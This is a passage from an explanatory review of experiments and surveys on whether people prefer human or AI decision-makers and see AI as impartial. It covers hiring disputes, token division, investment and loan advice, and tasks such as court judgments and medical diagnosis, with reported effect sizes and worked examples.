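| In the participant's favour | 63% | 37% |
| Could go either way | 37% | 63% |
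| Against the participant | 19% | 81% |

Most people wanted the impartial AI unless the human's bias would help them. However, they were told that the AI ignored demographics, which a real applicant could rarely be sure of.

A third experiment used a subtler hint of bias. Claudy and colleagues asked 318 people to imagine being a retail manager who was applying for a new job. Some imagined that people in their industry respected them, and others that people looked down on them. In the first group, 19.3% chose an AI interviewer over a human, compared with 41.4% in the second, so most people still chose the human even when they might face prejudice. The scenario also made the second group feel less qualified than the other candidates, which could have affected their choice for reasons unrelated to bias.

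### Bad news from an AI

Impartiality may also matter to people after a decision has gone against them. In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) report six experiments with 2,794 people. In the first, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over who deserved a job offer and credit for a project. Either a human resources manager or an AI settled the dispute.

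Participants rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale when they lost, but when they won, the two ratings did not differ significantly. The scale combined ratings of "fair", "lack of bias" and "impartial", so it comes close to measuring perceived impartiality. Losing lowered the manager's rating by 1.84 points and the AI's by 0.89, so the outcome affected ratings more than who had decided.

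The same pattern appeared when 421 American adults imagined a dispute over a bonus, and the AI's advantage after a loss was 0.53 points. In two further experiments, participants imagined causing a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. Mediation analyses suggested that seeing the AI as fairer made people more willing to accept being fired, but not more willing to accept a lighter penalty. These results resemble findings from the ultimatum game, in which people accepted a stingy offer more often from an AI than from a human.

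In another experiment, which involved a real but minor setback, Choi and Chao had 218 students click on dots as they appeared on a screen. Every student then learned that an AI or a research assistant had judged their practice round unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more before the final round. Students rated the AI as fairer, and those who thought the decision was fairer did better in the final round.

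The researchers also measured how objective and unemotional the decision-maker seemed. In their analysis, the AI's seeming lack of emotion helped explain the link with performance, but its perceived objectivity did not. Someone refused a loan by an AI may find some comfort in knowing that the AI did not dislike them, even if they doubt that it got the facts right.

This explanation is tentative because students rated the decision-maker after the final round, and those who had just done well may have felt more generous towards whoever had made them practise.

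The results also seem to conflict with the earlier finding that people are less pleased when an algorithm approves them than when a human does, but that the difference is smaller when they are rejected. Choi and Chao suggest this is because the people in the earlier research were applicants hoping to gain something, whereas the employees in their own experiments risked losing a position they already had. This explanation fits being fired better than missing a bonus, which is also something to gain.

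### Choosing an algorithm and liking its decisions less

People can choose an AI to decide for them and still prefer a human's decisions. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, measured both in an online experiment with real money. The 192 people affected by the decisions, nearly all of them students, earned tokens through tasks representing luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (solving a reasoning puzzle). The researchers then paired participants, showed them what each partner had earned, and asked whether a human or an algorithm should decide on a fair division.

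The human was an uninvolved participant who received a flat fee. The algorithm based its decisions on the researchers' survey of 506 people about fair divisions. For example, when one partner had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of those surveyed left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm had a 76% chance of doing the same. Participants knew that the algorithm applied patterns from a survey of several hundred people, but they didn't know the exact method.

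Participants each made six choices, with different partners, and chose the algorithm 63.25% of the time. In the slider experiment, by contrast, most workers who paid to choose a decider wanted a human. The computer in that experiment could only apply a single rule picked by lottery, which may have been less appealing than an algorithm based on the views of hundreds of people.

The 63.25% comes from sessions in which the human knew only how many tokens each partner had earned. In other sessions, everyone could also see which of two paintings each person, including the human decider, preferred. Even a trivial difference like this can lead people to favour their own group, but the algorithm's share hardly changed, at 63.89%. It was 64.63% when the human shared only the partner's taste, and 63.41% when the human shared only the participant's.

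Chugunova and Luhan conclude that impartiality did not drive the preference for the algorithm, whereas Claudy and colleagues found that bias strongly affected people's choices. The results may differ because Claudy and colleagues told participants outright that the human was biased, while Chugunova and Luhan only gave theirs a reason to suspect it. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, people who thought that humans find it hard to be unbiased were somewhat more likely to choose the algorithm, though the link was statistically weak. Their experiment therefore shows that a small risk of favouritism doesn't change many choices, but it doesn't rule out that a general belief in the algorithm's impartiality played some part.

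After making all their choices, participants saw how their tokens had been divided and rated each decision on seven-point scales. Human decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher for both fairness and satisfaction, even after Chugunova and Luhan adjusted for how many tokens people ended up with. Participants were no happier when they got the type of decision-maker they had chosen.

They cared more about whether a decision followed a consistent principle, such as equal shares or rewarding effort. An inconsistent decision lowered the fairness rating by 1.38 points, whether a human or the algorithm had made it. The algorithm treated each kind of token separately, so 13% of its decisions were inconsistent, compared with 3% of the humans'. The quarter-point gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in consistency.

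It can make sense to choose an AI whose decisions one will like less, because a choice depends on which outcomes people expect, while these ratings compare decisions with similar outcomes. Suppose a loan applicant expects an 80% chance of approval from an officer and 90% from the bank's AI. The applicant would rate an approval at 6 and a refusal at 2 if the AI decided, and either one 0.25 points higher if the officer did. The expected ratings are:

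Officer: (0.8 × 6.25) + (0.2 × 2.25) = 5.45

AI: (0.9 × 6) + (0.1 × 2) = 5.6

The applicant should choose the AI, even though they would prefer the officer's letter to an AI's letter with the same answer.

Participants in the token experiment gave little sign of reasoning this way. Their choices did not depend on whether common ideas of fairness would leave them with fewer tokens. They may instead have thought about general qualities such as even-handedness when choosing between a human and an algorithm, then wondered what the decider meant when rating a finished decision. Chugunova and Luhan suggest that people may like the algorithm's decisions less because it has no intentions, or because it followed a different principle from the one they expected.

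The human's advantage may also disappear after a loss. Participants who had not lost tokens overall were 0.37 points more satisfied with a human's decision than with the algorithm's, but among those who had lost tokens there was almost no gap. The difference between the two gaps fell just short of statistical significance, but it fits Choi and Chao's finding that people hold a loss against a human more than against an AI.

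### Comparisons with flawed humans

People judge an AI's impartiality partly by comparing it with the humans they have in mind. In the University of Exeter survey, more than 11,000 people in eight European countries rated how likely they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters when applying for a public-sector job. Thinking about AI first made people more critical of human recruiters, and those who considered human recruiters first were less worried about AI, so the comparison favored the AI in either order.

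The survey participants had learned nothing about how any particular AI treated applicants. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns that supporters of AI could win acceptance by dwelling on human failings instead of showing that their own system is fair. But the survey measured worry about discrimination, and a less worried applicant might still want a human to decide.

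Distrust of particular people may also lead someone to consult an AI. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 situations, such as wanting revenge on someone or needing to know when the light bulb was invented. For each situation, the students chose whether to consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. They chose the adult most often (35% of choices), followed by the chatbot (28%). They strongly preferred the chatbot for factual questions, but preferred humans for social and moral ones.

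Students who had less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the chatbot. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas interpret this as trust moving from people to AI. But the students had to choose one of the options, so a student who distrusted all three kinds of human had only the chatbot and the voice assistant left, and could have picked the chatbot without trusting it much. The study is also small and exploratory, and it did not test whether the students thought the chatbot was impartial.

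### When people prefer AI across many studies

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. To explain why results are mixed, it proposes that people prefer an AI when they think it is more capable than a human and they see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people favoured the AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they favoured the human by 0.50.

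According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders, rather than the original participants, rated how capable people would think the AI was in each situation and how much the task called for personal treatment. Sales forecasting, for example, meets both conditions.

Meeting only one condition doesn't seem to help an AI. With eight outliers removed, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports that people favoured the human by 0.43 standard deviations when the AI seemed capable but the task called for personal treatment, and by 0.47 when the task didn't call for it but the AI seemed less capable. When the AI met neither condition, they favoured the human by 0.36. This could explain why people still rate a personnel algorithm poorly when they consider it good with numbers but expect it to ignore the individual.

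Results varied widely across studies even when both conditions held. The supplement's estimates suggest that most new studies of such tasks would find between a slight preference for the human and a fairly strong preference for the AI. The meta-analysis includes only articles from 2022 or earlier, so it contains little or nothing about today's chatbots.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a second meta-analysis, covers 440 results from 76,142 participants and finds a small average preference against AI (0.21 standard deviations). It argues that this resistance depends heavily on the situation, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it. The average is therefore a poor guide to how people will react to any particular AI.

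Neither condition in the first meta-analysis is impartiality. People might count impartiality as part of capability, but the coders rated capability as a whole, so the analysis can't show how much impartiality contributed. It does suggest why impartiality might lead one applicant but not another to prefer the AI. An applicant with an ordinary payment record who fears prejudice may see no need for personal treatment, while the applicant who missed payments while in hospital needs someone to consider the reason.

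### Perceived and actual impartiality

Preferring an AI for its impartiality is justified only if the AI is impartial. An AI that learns from past decisions can copy the prejudices of the people who made them. The last experiment in *For Me or Against Me?* tested whether a reminder of this would change people's minds. Choi and Chao asked 1,092 people, mostly in Europe and Africa, to imagine that either a manager or an AI had denied them a bonus. Some of those who read about the AI also read that algorithms can learn to replicate managers' biases.

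Participants rated the AI as fairer than the manager when they had not read the warning, but not significantly fairer when they had. The published figures imply that the AI scored about 0.29 points above the manager without the warning and 0.16 points above with it, so the warning may have removed only about half of a small advantage. Chao and Choi conclude in an article for business leaders that people who read the warning no longer believed that the AI was impartial. This conclusion is too strong, because the AI's ratings with and without the warning did not differ significantly.

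Evidence about how AI systems judge people supports such a warning. Çelebi (2026), in *AI systems show systematic biases in decision-making, study finds*, describes research from the Hebrew University that found systematic and predictable biases in these judgments. The research examined more than 43,000 simulated decisions and about 1,000 human participants. The scenarios included lending money to a small business owner, assessing a babysitter, and deciding how much to donate to the founder of a nonprofit.

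People can also be wrong about human bias. In the token experiment, Chugunova and Luhan found no sign that the human deciders favoured people who shared their taste in paintings. Yet participants rated fairness and satisfaction about a third of a point lower when the deciders could see which painting they had chosen. The opportunity to discriminate was apparently enough to make the deciders seem less fair.

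A biased AI can make an otherwise impartial person biased. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment in which 528 Americans screened applicants for 16 kinds of job, using résumés from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without an AI, or with recommendations from a neutral one, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants picked the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time.

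The participants may not have noticed the bias, or may have assumed the AI had good reasons for its choices. Sophie Nightingale, a researcher quoted in Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, warns that people may rely on AI too much if they wrongly believe technology removes bias. An employer who uses AI to make hiring fairer should test its recommendations for bias rather than count on human reviewers to correct them.

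## Investing and lending

A financial adviser's results can be measured, for example by the percentage error of a share-price forecast or the yearly return of a pension fund, whereas an employee may never find out whether a promotion was fair. This should favour an AI adviser that sticks to the figures, never panics and earns no commission. If people still want a human to manage their money, it probably isn't because they think the task calls for compassion.

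Savers also have reasons to be careful. They can lose money that took decades to put aside, and luck affects markets so much that a few good years prove little about an adviser's skill. A human adviser may push whatever pays a commission, and a bank can program its AI to favour the bank's own funds. In the experiments described earlier, Hungarian participants trusted humans no more than AI with investments, but American participants trusted a credit analyst more than a statistical model with loans.

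### Who should run the fund

Niszczota and Kaszás (2020), in *Robo-investment aversion*, tested whether people object to algorithms managing investments. Their five experiments had 3,828 participants, all online workers.

In three of the experiments, participants imagined that either a human fund manager or a computer algorithm could decide which companies their pension or mutual fund would hold. The manager or algorithm might, for instance, drop companies in morally controversial industries or buy more of their shares. Participants rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The human scored higher each time, by 2.95 to 2.64, 3.45 to 2.83 and 3.48 to 2.58, with gaps of 0.25 to 0.81 standard deviations.

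The gap was narrower for controversial companies (0.47 standard deviations) than for ordinary ones (0.74). Niszczota and Kaszás had expected the opposite, because decisions about controversial companies seem to need a conscience. In one experiment, half of the participants read that dropping controversial companies might slightly reduce their returns, but they gave almost the same ratings as the other half. The question was about who had the right to decide, which people could answer without considering who would earn more.

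Another experiment offered participants double pay for choosing the more accurate of two forecasters. They looked at charts of past share prices and chose either a group of people with some investment knowledge or a neural network, a program that learns patterns from past data, to predict the later prices. Of the 705 participants, 52% chose the neural network, so there was no sign of a general aversion to algorithms. The share was 56.5% for ordinary companies and 47.8% for controversial ones. A company's morals have little to do with reading its price chart, so some participants may have carried a moral preference for humans into a numerical task.

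In the last experiment, 743 people faced a similar choice after learning that the humans and the algorithm had performed about equally well overall. The humans were chosen by 57.3%, and the kind of company made no difference. Some of those who chose the humans may still have expected them to do better, because the instructions also said that either side might be more accurate for particular stocks or industries. People who chose the humans mentioned industries four times as often as people who chose the algorithm.

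In their written explanations, people who chose the algorithm used the word "bias" eleven times as often as those who chose the humans, and "emotions" three times as often. Those who chose the humans wrote more about knowledge and experience. Some participants therefore saw objectivity as a reason to pick the algorithm even though it was no more accurate overall, but more participants picked the humans than the algorithm.

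The humans in these two experiments were other online workers who had done well in a pilot study. The preference for humans might have been stronger if the experiments had used professional fund managers. Experience with investing may matter too. In the last experiment, people who owned no mutual funds clearly preferred the humans, while fund owners showed almost no preference. Owning funds made no such difference to people's views on whether an algorithm should have the right to choose a fund's shares.

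### Doubting an AI and disliking it

Germann and Merkle (2023) also found no strong preference between a human and an algorithm in an experiment with financial incentives. According to Antoniou, their participants cared mainly about returns.

Antoniou's own paper includes a model that helps to explain why results differ. In this model, someone judging work by a human or an AI considers two things:

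value = expected quality − dislike of the source

The quality a person expects depends on what they already believe about the source and what they can see of the work. The more they can see, the less their earlier belief counts. A person can reject an AI because they doubt its ability or because they dislike using it, and good information about quality should reduce only the doubt.

Suppose a saver expects human advisers to score 6 out of 10 and AI advisers to score 5, and dislikes using an AI enough to take off another 0.3 points. The saver then sees evidence that a particular human and a particular AI both deserve a 7. If the evidence is thin, it might get a weight of only 0.2:

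H: (0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 7) = 6.2

AI: (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 7) − 0.3 = 5.1

With a long and clear record, the evidence might get a weight of 0.9:

H: (0.1 × 6) + (0.9 × 7) = 6.9

AI: (0.1 × 5) + (0.9 × 7) − 0.3 = 6.5

The human's lead shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.4, but it can't fall below 0.3, the part that comes from disliking AI. A saver who started out believing that AI was better could dislike it and still choose it. This would explain why Niszczota and Kaszás found no aversion to AI when people could bet on the more accurate forecaster, and mild aversion when accuracy was about equal.

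Participants in Antoniou's own experiment did not favour human answers to economic questions over those from AI chatbots, so Antoniou suggests that they neither doubted the chatbots' ability nor disliked them. A belief that chatbots were more able could in principle have offset a dislike of them, though the data gave no sign of this. Marking an answer right or wrong is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings, so people might not mind reading a chatbot's answer but still not want it to run their pension.

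### Forecasts by analysts and by AI

Savers often get advice from someone whose past accuracy they don't know. Verdickt's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* reports research on this situation with 3,600 Americans. In the largest experiment, 1,800 people with some investing experience predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They then read a forecast of 5% and could revise their own. The forecast came from analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, from analysts who used AI, or from an AI model alone.

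On average, participants moved their predictions about halfway to the forecast, so someone who had expected a return of 9% would have moved to about 7%. Participants moved significantly less when the analysts had used AI. They also found the forecast less credible when AI had helped produce it, and least credible when AI had produced it alone.

In a follow-up, participants read the forecast before learning who had made it. They still rated it nearly 0.3 points less credible on a seven-point scale when told it came from an AI, and about 0.2 points less credible when told it came from analysts who had used one. People told that the forecast came from ChatGPT, a familiar name, also tended to revise their own views less than those told it came from analysts, though the evidence for this was weaker.

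Participants in these experiments had little to gain from working out which source to believe, because the researchers would pay only €50, a year later, to each of the five people whose predictions came closest. Participants also had no track record for either the analysts or the AI, so in Antoniou's terms they had to rely mostly on their beliefs about the source. The credibility ratings suggest that doubt was at least part of the problem.

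Some groups were less doubtful than others. Verdickt reports that women were 7.5% more likely than men to trust the AI's advice, and people who knew more about AI were 10.1% more willing to listen to it. Supporters of the Democratic Party were also more open to it than other participants.

People also trusted some kinds of AI more than others. In a further experiment, 600 people received forecasts from an AI, but the description of its method varied. Participants moved further towards the forecast when they read that the AI used "ordinary least squares", a basic way of fitting a straight line to data. They did not when they read that it used "deep learning", although other research has found that deep learning forecasts returns better. The phrase "Best Linear Unbiased Estimator" also had no such effect, even though it can describe ordinary least squares itself. The name therefore seems to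 have mattered more than the method. Participants may have preferred a term they recognised, or one that sounded simple.

One result fits poorly with the idea that people punish an AI's mistakes more harshly than a human's. Some participants in the large experiment imagined that the forecaster had cut the prediction from 5% to 3% after six months. They lowered their own expectations, but the size of the drop did not differ significantly between AI and human forecasters. Imagining one correction is milder, however, than watching a model make repeated mistakes, as participants did in the original experiments on algorithm aversion.

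### How the advice sounds

Advice from an AI often sounds different from advice from a human, so people who react badly to it may be reacting to its tone rather than its source. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) separated the effects of tone and source label. They gave 285 American adults advice on decisions such as paying off credit card debt, building emergency savings and investing for the long term. Each piece of advice came in three styles with the same facts and recommendation: the neutral, impersonal voice of an AI assistant, the measured voice of a certified financial planner, and the chatty voice of an online community. Some participants saw a source label that matched the style, some saw one that didn't, and some saw no label.

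The style mattered more than the label. Participants found the planner's style clearer and better suited to the situation than the AI's, by 0.33 standard deviations, and worried less that it would mislead or harm someone. They also rated the online community's style better than the AI's on both measures, although they thought its author knew less.

An AI label made no significant difference compared with no label, but an expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable by 0.23 standard deviations. Some of the gap between humans and AI in other studies may therefore come from higher ratings of experts more than from lower ratings of AI. If so, the size of the gap would depend on which human the AI is compared with.

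Kapadia and colleagues generated the AI version with ChatGPT and wrote the two human-style versions by hand, so those two may have been better written. If tone was the cause, an AI may lose some appeal by sounding objective, because an impersonal voice can sound as if nobody has thought about the reader's situation. The stakes had a larger effect than any style or label, and people worried about harm 0.44 standard deviations more when the decision had large or lasting consequences.

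### What a human adviser adds

A bank that wants its customers to accept AI advice could put a banker between them and the AI. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks in autumn 2021. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans to strangers, which pay well unless the borrower defaults.

The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans, and it predicted with 73% accuracy whether a borrower would default. Then 27 of the bank's advisers judged a set of loans, saw the AI's estimate of the risk and made a final recommendation. In 70% of cases, they agreed with the AI about whether to invest. Their final recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance.

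The researchers then approached customers in two branches. The 130 customers in the final sample each considered ten loans, with €100 to invest in each. They made a decision, received advice and decided again. Some learned that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group got the banker's advice with no mention of the AI. At least one customer in ten would receive the real outcome of one decision, chosen at random.

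For four of the ten loans, the AI and the banker working with it gave identical advice. Customers followed it 79.2% of the time when a banker had been involved and 68.3% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice, a banker's involvement made customers an estimated 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow it. The increase was 21.3 points for riskier loans and 9.4 points for safer ones, but the increase for safer loans was not statistically significant.

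Customers seem to have valued the banker's involvement rather than the combination of banker and AI. Those who knew nothing of the AI followed the banker's advice at least as often as those who knew about it, which counts against the explanation that customers expected the two to catch each other's mistakes.

Yang and colleagues examined this further in an online experiment with 100 German speakers. Everyone received the same advice, either from an AI or from a banker working with one, and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. The researchers found no evidence that people followed the banker's advice because they thought it was more accurate. They attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser, especially when they were unsure what to do.

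These experiments come close to showing that a human can raise acceptance without improving the advice, but they don't show that people would accept a banker who merely reads out an AI's answer. The bankers in the field experiment had judged the loans themselves and had the final say, and customers knew that a banker had worked on the advice. A customer who discovered that the banker always copied the AI might feel cheated.

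In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), participants decided how much money to give a financial adviser to invest. In an exploratory comparison, they gave AI advisers 0.27 standard deviations less than human ones. They did not give significantly more to an AI with a certificate, or to one whose makers had proved mathematically that it worked as specified, than to an AI with no such assurance. A certificate might replace a banker if people mainly wanted a guarantee of quality, so the results fit the idea that a banker offers something else.

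People may trust a human adviser more than an AI because they feel that the human cares about them. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky in which people imagined investing a $10,000 inheritance. They were more willing to switch funds on their romantic partner's advice than on an AI's. The feeling that the adviser cared about them explained this difference better than the adviser's competence did. Partners were equally persuasive whether or not they had used AI.

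However, the AI was just as persuasive as the partner once the researchers called it "Alex". The choice was hypothetical, and a name doesn't make an AI care about anyone. Hermann warns that companies should help customers understand an AI's limits instead of trying to maximise their trust. The same warning applies to a banker whose presence makes people more comfortable. The savings bank's customers earned more by following the banker's version because seven of the ten recommendations were right. If the AI had been unreliable and the banker hadn't noticed, the same comfort would have cost them money.

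### Borrowers and bank customers

Borrowers have less reason than investors to value accuracy. An investor gains when an AI correctly predicts that a loan will go bad, but the applicant does not get the loan. Evidence that persuades investors to accept AI, such as a record of accurate forecasts, may therefore do little to persuade applicants.

Xu and Qi found in *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?* that bank customers generally preferred a human loan officer's decision, which they saw as more humane and trustworthy. They were more willing to accept an algorithm's decision when they felt they could understand how it was made. Friendly interfaces and interactive features also helped somewhat.

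Some kinds of transparency give applicants information they can act on. If a bank explains that it refused a loan because of a short credit history, the applicant can wait a year or point out an account the bank missed. A friendly interface also makes the algorithm more acceptable, but it gives applicants no such information. A bank could therefore get customers to accept its algorithm without giving them any way to tell whether they were treated fairly.

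Surveys show that people are wary of AI in banking more generally. *Embracing gen AI* (Loschiavo, Armantier and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, using survey data from 2024. People in the United States and Italy rated their trust in AI tools relative to human-run services, from 1 (much less trust in the AI) to 7 (much more). For banking, the average was 2.8 in the United States and 2.6 in Italy. The averages for education were higher, at 3.6 and 3.4, but still below the midpoint of 4.

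Americans and Italians both thought they were unlikely to ask an AI for financial advice in the following year, with average ratings of 2.1 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). Yet Italians were more optimistic than Americans that AI would improve their finances. Loschiavo and colleagues suggest that Italians may think it too risky to consult an AI without a professional's oversight, but trust banks to use AI well on their behalf. Italians may also expect AI to make them richer by helping the economy as a whole.

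Worries about privacy may have lowered these ratings, so they don't show that people think an AI would make worse decisions about their money. In *Survey evidence on gen AI and households*, Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues (2024) found that respondents to the American survey worried about companies leaking or misusing their data. Respondents trusted banks and other financial institutions more than big technology companies to keep data safe when using AI. Someone who gave AI banking a 2 may have been worried that a technology company would read their bank statements.

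Women reported significantly lower trust in AI than men in that survey, but Verdickt found women more open than men to AI stock market forecasts. People's stated trust in AI in general can therefore differ from how they respond to a specific piece of its advice. Behaviour may also have changed since 2024. Kapadia and colleagues cite a more recent survey in which 51% of 4,000 American consumers had used AI for financial advice or information.

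### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in what people had to decide, what they could earn and what they knew about performance.

| Experiment | Decision | Reward | Known performance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niszczota and Kaszás, choosing a fund's shares | Who may decide? | None | None | Preferred the human |
| Niszczota and Kaszás, paid forecasts | Who will be more accurate? | Double pay | None | No overall preference |
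| Niszczota and Kaszás, equal performers | Who should forecast? | Nothing to gain on average | About equal overall | Preferred the humans |
| Verdickt, share forecasts | How much will shares return? | Small chance of €50 | None | Moved less if analysts used AI |
| Yang and colleagues, bank customers | Invest in this loan? | Chance of a real payout | AI's accuracy | Followed the AI more with a banker involved |

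Financial incentives alone can't explain why some studies find aversion to algorithms and others don't. Niszczota and Kaszás found none when they paid participants for accuracy, and Germann and Merkle found none in their incentivised experiment. But the savings bank's customers could also earn real money, and they still followed the AI less when it worked alone.

The difference may come from what people were rewarded for. Niszczota and Kaszás paid people to pick the better forecaster, which made them compare the two on accuracy and gave those who believed in the algorithm a reason to choose it. Each of the bank's customers had only one source of advice and had to decide whether to risk €100 on a stranger's loan, so their comfort with that source could matter more.

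Most of these results would make sense if people had a fairly small dislike of relying on AI for financial decisions and their beliefs about its accuracy varied widely. The dislike would show up when the AI and the human performed equally well, as in the last experiment by Niszczota and Kaszás and in the online experiment with German speakers. Doubt about the AI's accuracy could add to the dislike, as it seems to have done among the Americans who read share forecasts, while confidence in the AI could outweigh it. Antoniou's participants showed no dislike, perhaps because they had nothing to lose by accepting a chatbot's answer.

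The experiments provide less evidence on whether people would value an AI's freedom from self-interest. Yang and colleagues paid their bankers for accurate recommendations, and a romantic partner usually shares in the couple's losses, so neither the bankers nor the partners had much reason to give self-serving advice. But savers often deal with advisers who earn more by selling one fund than another. In the experiments on ethical compliance, people preferred an AI to an executive whose pay depended on profit, and they might also prefer an AI to an adviser on commission.

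## Medicine, courts, hiring and public services

People in Switzerland want AI to play a larger part in planning an investment than in diagnosing a disease, choosing an employee or deciding a court case. In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) surveyed 923 adults in the German-speaking part of the country. Participants rated 17 tasks on three scales from 0 to 100. They first rated how objective each task itself was, not how objective a human or an AI would be in doing it. They then divided the task between a human and an AI, from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). Finally, they rated how risky an error would be.

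### Objective tasks that people keep for humans

Participants considered delivering a court judgment slightly more objective than searching for information (62.98 compared with 59.28), but they wanted far less AI in court judgments (21.57 compared with 66.78). They also thought errors were much riskier in a court judgment (71.12) than in a search (40.23).

Across all 17 tasks, people wanted more AI involvement in objective tasks and less in risky ones. Preferred involvement rose by 0.80 standard deviations for each standard deviation of objectivity, holding risk constant, and fell by 0.70 for each standard deviation of risk, holding objectivity constant. (The paper's abstract reverses the result for objectivity, but its regression and conclusion both support the result given here.) The two effects partly offset each other because people also rated the more objective tasks as riskier. Without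 controlling for risk, the correlation between objectivity and preferred AI involvement is only about 0.36, calculated from the published averages.

The regression also gives an expected level of AI involvement for each task:

expected AI involvement = 14.8 + (1.06 × objectivity) − (0.66 × risk)

The paper prints 0.07 for risk, but this must be a misprint, because only 0.66 fits its published averages. For a court judgment, the formula gives 14.8 + (1.06 × 62.98) − (0.66 × 71.12), or about 35. The table compares some of the expected figures with what people wanted.

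| Task | Objectivity | Risk | Expected AI involvement | Preferred AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 59 | 40 | 51 | 67 |
| Making a weather forecast | 63 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| Planning an investment | 53 | 63 | 29 | 48 |
| Grading a school maths exam | 69 | 42 | 60 | 49 |
| Determining creditworthiness | 62 | 56 | 44 | 41 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 65 | 72 | 36 | 33 |
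| Selecting a medical treatment | 59 | 71 | 31 | 31 |
| Selecting a job candidate | 52 | 53 | 35 | 26 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 63 | 71 | 35 | 22 |

Objectivity and risk account for only about 16 points of the 45-point gap between how much AI people wanted in searching for information and in delivering a court judgment. For the two medical tasks, however, people wanted about as much AI as the formula based on these two factors predicts.

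People wanted less AI than expected in court judgments, hiring and exams, which all involve judging what another person has earned or deserves. They wanted more than expected in searches, forecasts and investment plans, for which many people already use computers. These patterns are only suggestive and may be due to chance, because the expected figures come from a formula fitted to just 17 averages. Determining creditworthiness also involves judging a person, but people wanted about as much AI there as expected.

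Few participants wanted to exclude AI entirely. Even for court judgments, 23.7% gave the whole task to the human, and for medical diagnosis 12.9% did. However, participants were not told what the AI would do. Someone who gave it a fifth of the task in a court judgment may have pictured it looking up past cases while the judge decided.

### What a line of information changes

In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked representative samples in six countries to choose between a human and an algorithm in ten situations, most involving a serious risk. A strong majority in every country preferred the human.

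Briefly describing the human's expertise increased that majority by only three percentage points, while describing the data behind the algorithm just as briefly reduced it by eleven. With both descriptions, the majority shrank by eight points, the sum of the two effects. People probably assume that a doctor or judge has relevant training, so they learn little from a sentence about it, but they may have no idea what an algorithm bases its decisions on.

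Eleven points is a large effect for one line of text, but it isn't enough to reverse a strong majority. If a hypothetical 70% of people had preferred the human at first, 59% still would after reading about the data. Among people with good past experiences of algorithms, the same information was associated with a preference for the algorithm. This is a correlation, and people who already liked algorithms may have remembered their experiences more fondly.

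An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), found less initial resistance. People with no information were about equally divided between human and algorithm. Sunstein and Reisch called those findings highly preliminary, so the later study's representative samples are better evidence of what the public prefers.

### Medicine

People may resist medical AI largely because they trust doctors so much. *Paging Dr. JARVIS! Do people accept risk management advice from artificial intelligence* (Larkin, Drummond and Árvai) compared medicine with finance in an experiment with about a thousand Americans. Half imagined having a tumour that might either stay harmless or spread and kill them, and had to choose between immediate surgery and waiting a year. The rest imagined owning shares in oil and gas companies that renewable energy companies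 might soon outperform, and had to choose between moving their money now and waiting a year.

Participants chose whether to act or wait and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They then received a recommendation, either from their own doctor or financial adviser or from an AI working without direct human supervision, and chose again. To calculate the weight on advice, the researchers converted each answer to a scale from 0 (certain to wait) to 100 (certain to act) and counted a recommendation to wait as 0 and one to act as 100.

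Averaged over both recommendations, the results were:

| Situation | Weight on human advice | Weight on AI advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Investments | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The gap was about three times as large in medicine as in finance, almost entirely because people gave more weight to the doctor than to the financial adviser. They gave the AI about the same weight in both. Participants also said they trusted medical professionals more than financial ones (5.40 versus 4.42 on a seven-point scale).

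This makes it hard to attribute the medical gap to fear of what an AI might do when a life is at risk, because that fear should have led people to give AI advice noticeably less weight in the tumour scenario. The danger may instead have made them want a doctor. The wording also favoured the doctor, because participants were comparing someone who already treated them with an unfamiliar machine. The choices were hypothetical. About a fifth of participants moved away from the advice they received, and the researchers counted this as giving it no weight.

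Patients now often read an AI's advice in full before deciding whether to believe it, but whether the advice is labelled as human or AI still affects their trust. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people answers that either medical professionals or the AI model GPT-4 had written to health questions. They labelled some answers as human and others as AI, regardless of who had written them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 5.

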